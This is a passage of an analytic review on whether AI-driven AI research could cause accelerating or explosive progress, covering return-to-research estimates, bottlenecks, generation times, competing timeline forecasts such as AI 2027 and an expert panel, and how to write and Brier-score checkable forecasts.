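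METR's later finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast is mainly evidence about how capability affects research effort. If AI caused the doubling, it must be adding a lot of effort. Cotra infers a tenfold uplift. If that had built up over the same 16 points, it would be about 15% per point, which is right at the threshold. But Anthropic has built stronger models since Opus 4.8, so the uplift is spread over more points and comes to less than 15% for each. Like the fourfold figure, it also covers labor rather than all research effort.

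METR's public results aren't enough to calculate the return to research. That calculation requires the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and of every research input, and the assessment's measures of algorithmic progress are redacted. The public results also don't show how much a gain in efficiency adds to capability. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent stall, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis too.

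Economic feedback could also push the total past 1. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this feedback to the feedback from research in a larger version of the model. If research contributes 0.6, economic feedback would have to contribute more than 0.4. Nobody knows whether it does, because the calculation needs five more elasticities. Economic feedback is also slower, since data centres take years to build and local opposition can block them. It stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

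### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

An AI system can improve AI without being good at everything, so Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. A company could therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms while its models improved only slowly at running a business or treating patients.

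Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if gains in efficiency keep carrying over to them. Suppose the research feedback adds up to 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. If the carry-over to broad capabilities shrinks by 0.3% for every 1% gain in efficiency, the total for broad capabilities is $1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9$, and their growth slows.

The evidence so far fits this picture fairly well. METR's doubling is for well-specified tasks. Designing evaluations is much less well specified, and METR's staff found no use for the ones that models designed. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

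Even within AI research, acceleration could be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, total computation falls from 100 units to 55, and training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 50.5, and training becomes 1.98 times as efficient. However much AI improves that process, training can't become twice as efficient unless the other process improves too.

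A spurt can also end because a process is already close to its limit. If code uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, as with faster code, and less with new network designs, which may take an expensive training run to test. So the parts of the work that speed up first may be the ones with the least room to improve. A spurt would look just like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, and the feedback condition could hold for a while. To tell them apart, a company would need to record which parts of its algorithms were improving and how much further each could improve.

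### How long each generation takes

A company has to design, train and test a new AI model before that model can help build its successor. The growth model leaves out this delay and treats progress as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th generation and $\Delta A_n$ the amount it adds to capability. Ord's theorem is that capability reaches infinity by a fixed date if and only if both of these hold:

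$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and their finite gains have a finite total. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability has a ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If the times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations fit before a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

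Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers had taken over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers run on the computers they improve, so they now work twice as fast and the next doubling takes one year, then half a year, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

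By the end of year four there have been infinitely many doublings. Shrinking generation times don't always have this result. If the machines instead became two, three and then four times as fast as the first, and so on, the generations would take $2$, $1$, $\tfrac{2}{3}$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ years and so on. Those times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite.

If no generation can take less than three months, Solomonoff's loop runs as before for the first four doublings, which take 3.75 years, and then continues at four doublings a year. At year four, when the original version reaches infinity, this one has completed five doublings and its computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. They are 512 times as fast at year five and more than 500 million times as fast at year ten. There is no singularity, but growth of 16-fold a year would still be worrying.

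The limit still applies if each generation brings bigger gains. A company might release a new model every three months, with capability multiplying by 2, then 4, then 16. The average time per doubling would fall from three months to six weeks to about three weeks, and growth would be faster than exponential. But only four models would come out each year, so capability would still be finite on any given date.

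Three months is realistic today, since GovAI reports that the largest training runs can take that long or longer. Other loops have very different lengths. According to Ord, replacing the current machines for printing chips takes decades, while rewriting a harness can take seconds. But the fast loops improve only a small part of the system, and their gains soon run out if the rest stays the same, as happened in several of the harness experiments.

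In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explored how AI could shorten the slow loops by making each new model quicker to train. Ord agrees that this could cause a period of very fast growth, but he doesn't expect it to continue forever, and he says Eth and Davidson don't either. Companies can also skip the long training run and keep improving an existing model with further training, though GovAI says it is unclear how far that can go.

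Ord thinks a plausible path has four stages. Progress starts exponential, at the pace of human research. AI then shortens the generations, and growth speeds up. Once the generations can't get shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Eventually it levels off as the systems approach some limit. On this path, the feedback condition could hold for years without leading to a singularity.

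### The dispute over bottlenecks

A lot of evidence supports Thorstad's objection that the easy ideas run out. In a 2020 study, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. But this doesn't refute the argument for an intelligence explosion, because AI systems doing the research would supply more and more effort. The disagreement is about whether this workforce would grow fast enough, which depends on whether the return to research, $\lambda/\beta$, is above 1.

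GovAI's briefing, which Eth and Davidson co-wrote, cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and a value above 1 means that progress would accelerate after full automation. The uncertainty is large, though. The 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend well below 1, and one of them runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

GovAI also calculates how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three areas, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because adding people usually leads to more duplicated work. Halving both numbers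 gives a more reasonable $\lambda$ of 0.7 and keeps the return to research the same, but progress then takes about 32 months to become ten times as fast. The estimates are therefore stronger evidence that progress would accelerate than of how quickly it would do so.

The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which GovAI says probably makes the return to research look too high. Some software improvements may have worked only because companies had bigger computers to run them on. But most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, which would make the return look too low.

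Extra AI researchers may also add less than extra human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. People cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, but they kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer models might also keep improving the training for longer. Still, a million copies of one model would contribute less than a million human researchers if the copies all found the same easy improvements and then got stuck.

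Hard-to-automate tasks could also hold the loop back. If a tenth of the work still needs people and they work no faster, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold, even if AI does the rest instantly. Further acceleration would require AI to keep taking over the remaining work. GovAI cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this problem, but says there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

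The most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI comes up with ten times as many ideas but the company can test only as many as before, progress speeds up only to the extent that AI picks better ideas to test.

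More efficient algorithms might not let the company run more experiments. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computing power as the largest training run. If the company uses its efficiency gains to train a more capable model rather than to shrink that run, the run and each experiment still need as many chips as before, so the number of experiments stays the same even as the number of AI researchers grows. But if small experiments of a fixed size are informative enough, every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more of them.

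In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labor and computing power to try to measure how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. GovAI says the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they do. The briefing replies that researchers can already predict a large model's performance from very small ones, and that AI could improve these predictions, reduce the computing power that experiments need, or find ideas that need less testing. These hopes are reasonable, but nobody has tried the methods at the scales where they would have to work.

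Some algorithms may also need big training runs to be useful at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic efficiency for initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, once a company had found the best algorithms its training compute could use, more research would add nothing without more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their chip supplies were growing and they were looking for such algorithms. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

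Data limits progress in fewer areas. GovAI expects the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have reduced their dependence on internet text by training models on problems whose answers can be checked. AI research suits this approach because an agent can change some code, run it and measure what happens. Cunningham and colleagues say AI could also help to build new environments for models to practise in. Biology, by contrast, often needs slow and expensive laboratory work. If that doesn't change, a shortage of data is more likely to make AI's other abilities fall behind than to stop AI from improving AI.

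## Turning the measurements into a forecast

A prediction of "human-level AI by 2030" could come true under one definition of human level and be decades too early under another. Two forecasters who give different dates from the same measurements may disagree about what will happen, about what "human-level" means, or both.

### One record, four dates

Suppose a company releases three generations of a model, a year apart, and testers record how each one does:

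| Measurement | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set tasks completed, with unlimited spending | 60% | 80% | 92% | 90% |
| Cost per task at a 60% success rate | $8,000 | $2,000 | $500 | – |
| Cost per task at a 90% success rate | out of reach | out of reach | $16,000 | $1,000 |
| Practice needed to master an unfamiliar job | 2,560 hours | 1,280 hours | 640 hours | 10 hours |
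| Desk occupations in which the model matches a good professional | 3% | 6% | 11% | – |

If human-level intelligence means attaining set goals at any cost, it arrives in year 2, when the third generation beats the professionals' 90%.

If it means attaining those goals at the same cost as a human, the third generation is still 16 times too expensive. The price of a 60% success rate has fallen fourfold each year. If the price of a 90% success rate falls as fast, it will drop by the required factor of $16 = 4^2$ in two more years, so the forecast is year 4.

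If it means learning new tasks as efficiently as people do, the date is year 8. The practice needed has halved each year, and 640 hours is $64 = 2^6$ times what a person needs, so the model is six halvings away. (This counts only experience. Counting computation and prior knowledge as well could make the date later.)

If it means doing all non-physical work, the calculation has to use odds, because a percentage can't keep doubling. The odds that the model matches a professional in a randomly chosen desk occupation have gone from 1 to 32, to 1 to 16, to 1 to 8. Covering 99% of occupations means odds of 99 to 1, which is 792 times the latest figure. That takes $\log_2 792 \approx 9.6$ more doublings, so the date is late in year 11. The curve never reaches exactly 100%, so it gives no date for covering every occupation.

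The dates are almost ten years apart even though everyone accepts the same table. If one forecaster thinks that all these trends will run twice as fast from year 2 onwards, the date for 99% of desk work becomes about five years earlier, and the other dates move by less. In this example, a large disagreement about the facts changes the forecast less than the choice of definition does. Three data points are a poor basis for extrapolating ten years ahead, so the latest dates are the least reliable.

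### Extrapolating from a doubled pace

The real forecasts with the shortest timelines start from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra reasons that going from modest help from AI to a doubled pace took about a year's worth of progress. If each further doubling also takes a year's worth of progress, the next one takes six months, because progress is now twice as fast. The one after that takes three months, then six weeks, and so on, for a total of 12 months. *Crunch time is now more than ever*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), quotes her as saying that this "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra doesn't expect capabilities to become infinite, but she thinks software is still very far from its limits.

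The date depends heavily on the assumption that the acceleration compounds. Suppose superintelligence is six years away at the old pace:

| What happens to the doubled pace | Time to make six years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 36 months |
| It doubles once a year | 24 months |
| It doubles after every year's worth of progress | 11.8 months |

In the last row, which follows Cotra's assumption, the sixth year's worth of progress would take less than six days. A large training run takes about three months, so companies would have to make most of the later gains without one. A one-time jump followed by a steadier pace fits METR's data about as well. Cotra's calculation is a good reason to take a very fast path seriously, but it is weak evidence for any particular date.

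Dropping the compounding assumption moves the predicted date back only a little. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points to extrapolations in which superhuman AI arrives as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubling was a one-time jump. Häggström quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three and thinks it is more likely than not within three years. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as next year. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

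### Forecasting when AI takes over the research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts more specific milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), has a simple method for dating it. Let $U$ be the uplift AI gives to coding, where 1 means no help at all. If $U - 1$ doubles every $T$ months, the wait is

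$$T \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{target}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. At that rate, uplift would reach the target in $5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21$ months, in about May 2028.

Uncertainty about how much AI helps today can move the date this formula gives by a year. If we keep the same target and doubling time but start in November, the wait is 18 months with Kwa's best guess of 2.5 for the uplift from coding agents, and just over five months with Cotra's estimate of 10. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra's figure covers all research labor rather than only coding.

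*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. METR's report changed the group's expectations considerably. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably be reached in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

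The group's methods give different dates for this milestone. It gets mid-2028 by extrapolating the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, late 2027 by extrapolating the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and February 2027 from its main model, restricted to paths that match METR's estimate. The main model deserves some suspicion because in August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November, the speedup the group now infers from METR's report. The group has looked for the reason for this mismatch but hasn't reached any strong conclusions.

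### How AI 2027 has fared

The same group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent during 2027 by automating AI research. It contained many predictions about the intervening years, so it is one of the few forecasts of an intelligence explosion that people can already check.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Kokotajlo's previous scenario as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this isn't an independent judgement.

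*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace by early 2026. An event predicted for 20 months after *AI 2027* was published would take about 31 months at that pace. The AI Futures Project calculated that the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 at that pace, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff.

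By August the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts the scenario's prediction of coding automation in early 2026 as a clear success, and its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind as roughly right. Contrary to the scenario, China hadn't merged its leading AI projects, and AI companies' security was worse than described. The group's biggest numerical error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI, although they suspect they chose a bad survey to measure it. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the *acceleration* due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

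These grades depend on what the grader includes. One of the graders said on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' valuations were growing at 44% of the predicted speed at the time of grading, but were about on trend a few months later. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a separate scorecard from April, lists 53 predictions. It counts 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The success rate is 51% if all 53 predictions are included, or 87% if only the 31 with a clear result are.

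The record shows that the group was good at predicting progress in coding. It is much weaker evidence about whether automated research leads to superintelligence within months, because the scenario doesn't reach that part until 2027. Forecasters at FutureSearch had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. They report that three members of the group moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and that two of the three moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026.

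### A panel that expects a broad milestone around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

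- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert expected this to happen in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

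Those dates assume that the milestone is reached this century, and both groups gave that a median probability of 80%. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of reaching it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, rising to 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers, but "AGI by 2050" still overstates what the experts expect.

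The same people gave earlier dates for a narrower milestone, an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The gap of about twenty years between these dates and the AGI dates comes from how the two milestones are defined, because the same panel answered both questions in the same survey.

The panel may also be underestimating progress. Its experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. Time horizon is a narrow measure, but this result is a reason to expect that the panel would give earlier dates now, especially after METR's report on Anthropic.

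### Which disagreements are about facts

| Source | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Cotra | Extreme superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds smoothly |
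| Linch | AI can surpass people in every cognitive domain | As early as 2028 or 2029 with no further speedup |
| Patel | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Most of the panel agrees that affordable, commercially available AI beats strong professionals in every desk job | 2050, if it happens this century |

Some of the spread comes from definitions. For example, the panel's milestone requires a system that customers can buy, but an AI company might keep its best research model to itself. The milestone also requires a majority to agree, which could happen years after the capability exists.

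The gap between these forecasts reflects different expectations about what will happen, as well as different definitions. Lifland and colleagues require AI to beat *top* experts, while the panel compares it with the 90th percentile. Although their bar is higher in this respect, they give AI about even odds of clearing it before 2028, whereas the panel expects its own milestone around 2050. They also assume no deliberate slowdown and wrote after METR's report, but it is hard to see how those differences could account for more than twenty years.

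Comparing forecasts often means treating forecasters as if they shared a definition. FutureSearch did this for a chart of leading forecasters. It defined the milestone as the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and admitted that for some of the forecasters this was "a bit of a stretch". A single definition can also include abilities that AI gains at different times. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* looks at Anthropic's term "powerful AI", which includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. Linch points out that AI can already solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but nobody has agreed on who would judge the novels. Redwood doubts that Anthropic's prediction will come true.

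The most important factual dispute is whether success on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of self-improvement use tasks with easily verifiable answers. When they had leading agents do AI research and write papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the results.

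GovAI mentions an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This doesn't contradict Kapoor and colleagues' result, because workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, and getting one paper accepted is much easier than doing open-ended research well. Linch gives a better reply, arguing that METR's finding suggests AI research is closer to mathematics than to running a business. If most of the work of improving AI is checkable, progress could accelerate a great deal while agents still write bad papers, but the acceleration will fade if the uncheckable part, such as choosing what to study, soon limits progress.

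In interviews, researchers split along similar lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed 25 of them. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so and nine were academics. Most of those at the companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas or judging them, which they often expected to be harder for AI.

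Of the 25 people interviewed, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on the subject, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so these numbers don't estimate what AI researchers in general believe. The interviews are more useful for understanding why people disagree. They also predate most of the evidence from 2026. One participant proposed a tenfold uplift to researchers as a milestone, and Cotra estimates that Anthropic has now reached it.

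### Writing a forecast that can turn out wrong

A forecast that others can score needs six things:

1. *A measure* that somebody will publish. METR's redactions show the danger of relying on a company's private data. A test that the best systems will soon saturate is risky too.
2. *A threshold.* GovAI cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. At METR's rate of one doubling every 129 days, Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 17.4 hours in April 2026 would grow to about seven months of full-time work by June 2028. Its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would grow to only about five and a half weeks.
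3. *A budget.* The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, allowed AI to cost up to five times as much as human labor.
4. *A judge.* If a panel decides, the forecast is partly about the panel's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers found an error involving a question framed in this way.
5. *A date.* In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training one model. Its writers marked this as a miss a year later, although events then caught up with it. They accept the penalty, because otherwise a forecaster could always say that the event was still to come.
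6. *A probability*, with any conditions attached. The AI Futures Project hadn't always made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. It now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

One of Field and colleagues' participants, a forecasting researcher, warned that the more concrete a threshold becomes, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". For example, a company could pass a coding threshold without causing an intelligence explosion, or cause one without passing the threshold. Asking several narrow questions reduces this problem.

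For goal attainment, a question could be:

> By December 31, 2027, will an AI agent complete at least 70% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a human professional's standard, at an average cost no higher than the professionals' fees? The index's graders decide, and the question is void if they stop publishing results.

Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 41.3%, so the odds of success would have to rise about 3.3-fold. They rose about 27-fold in the previous 13 months, but the remaining projects may be harder, and those results did not have this cost limit.

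A question about new capabilities also has to rule out extra attempts and memorised answers:

> Specialists write 200 research problems with checkable answers after a new model has finished training. They keep the problems that Claude Fable 5.2 fails to solve in 300 attempts each. Will a model released in 2027 solve at least half of the remaining problems within 20 attempts each, with the same harness and at no more than $100 per attempt? Three specialists who don't know which model produced each answer will judge the answers by March 31, 2028.

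Even if Fable 5.2 had a 1% chance per attempt on every remaining problem, 20 more attempts would solve only about 18% of them. A model that solved half of them would be doing more than retrying.

Self-sustaining acceleration is the hardest to ask about, because somebody has to hold the outside inputs fixed:

> If an AI research group keeps its staff, chips and purchased data fixed for a year, will its algorithmic efficiency grow by a larger percentage in each quarter than in the quarter before? An independent evaluator with full access decides the answer. The question is void if no group completes such a test by the end of 2028.

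Four unrelated numbers will be in rising order only one time in 24, so a "yes" would be fairly good evidence of acceleration over that year, though a growth spurt could also produce it. A forecaster should give a separate probability that anyone will run the test, since a leading company has little reason to stop buying chips for a year.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier rule scores a forecast by its squared error. If $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

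$$(p - o)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and saying 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster answers the question about the Remote Labor Index for three deadlines, and an agent first passes the threshold in the middle of 2028:

| Deadline | Forecast | Passed by then? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 40% | No | $0.4^2 = 0.16$ |
| End of 2028 | 70% | Yes | $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ |
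| End of 2030 | 90% | Yes | $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ |

The average is about 0.087. Someone who had said 90%, 95% and 99% would average 0.27, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, because the 90% forecast for 2027 would score 0.81.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40% expects a score of $0.4 \times 0.36 + 0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.24$ from saying so. Claiming more certainty by saying 10% raises the expected score to 0.33, which is worse.

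A score means little by itself, since anyone can do well on easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and concludes that forecasters have to compete on the same questions. One question isn't enough either, and the three deadlines above don't solve this because they all depend on the same event. A single surprise can raise or lower the scores on all three.

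Even a precise forecast is hard to score if outsiders can't tell whether the predicted event happened. In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. If that happened, the forecast scores at least 0.92, which is terrible, but if the true figure was 1.6, it scores almost 0, which is nearly perfect. METR's estimate is too uncertain for anyone outside Anthropic to say which score is right.
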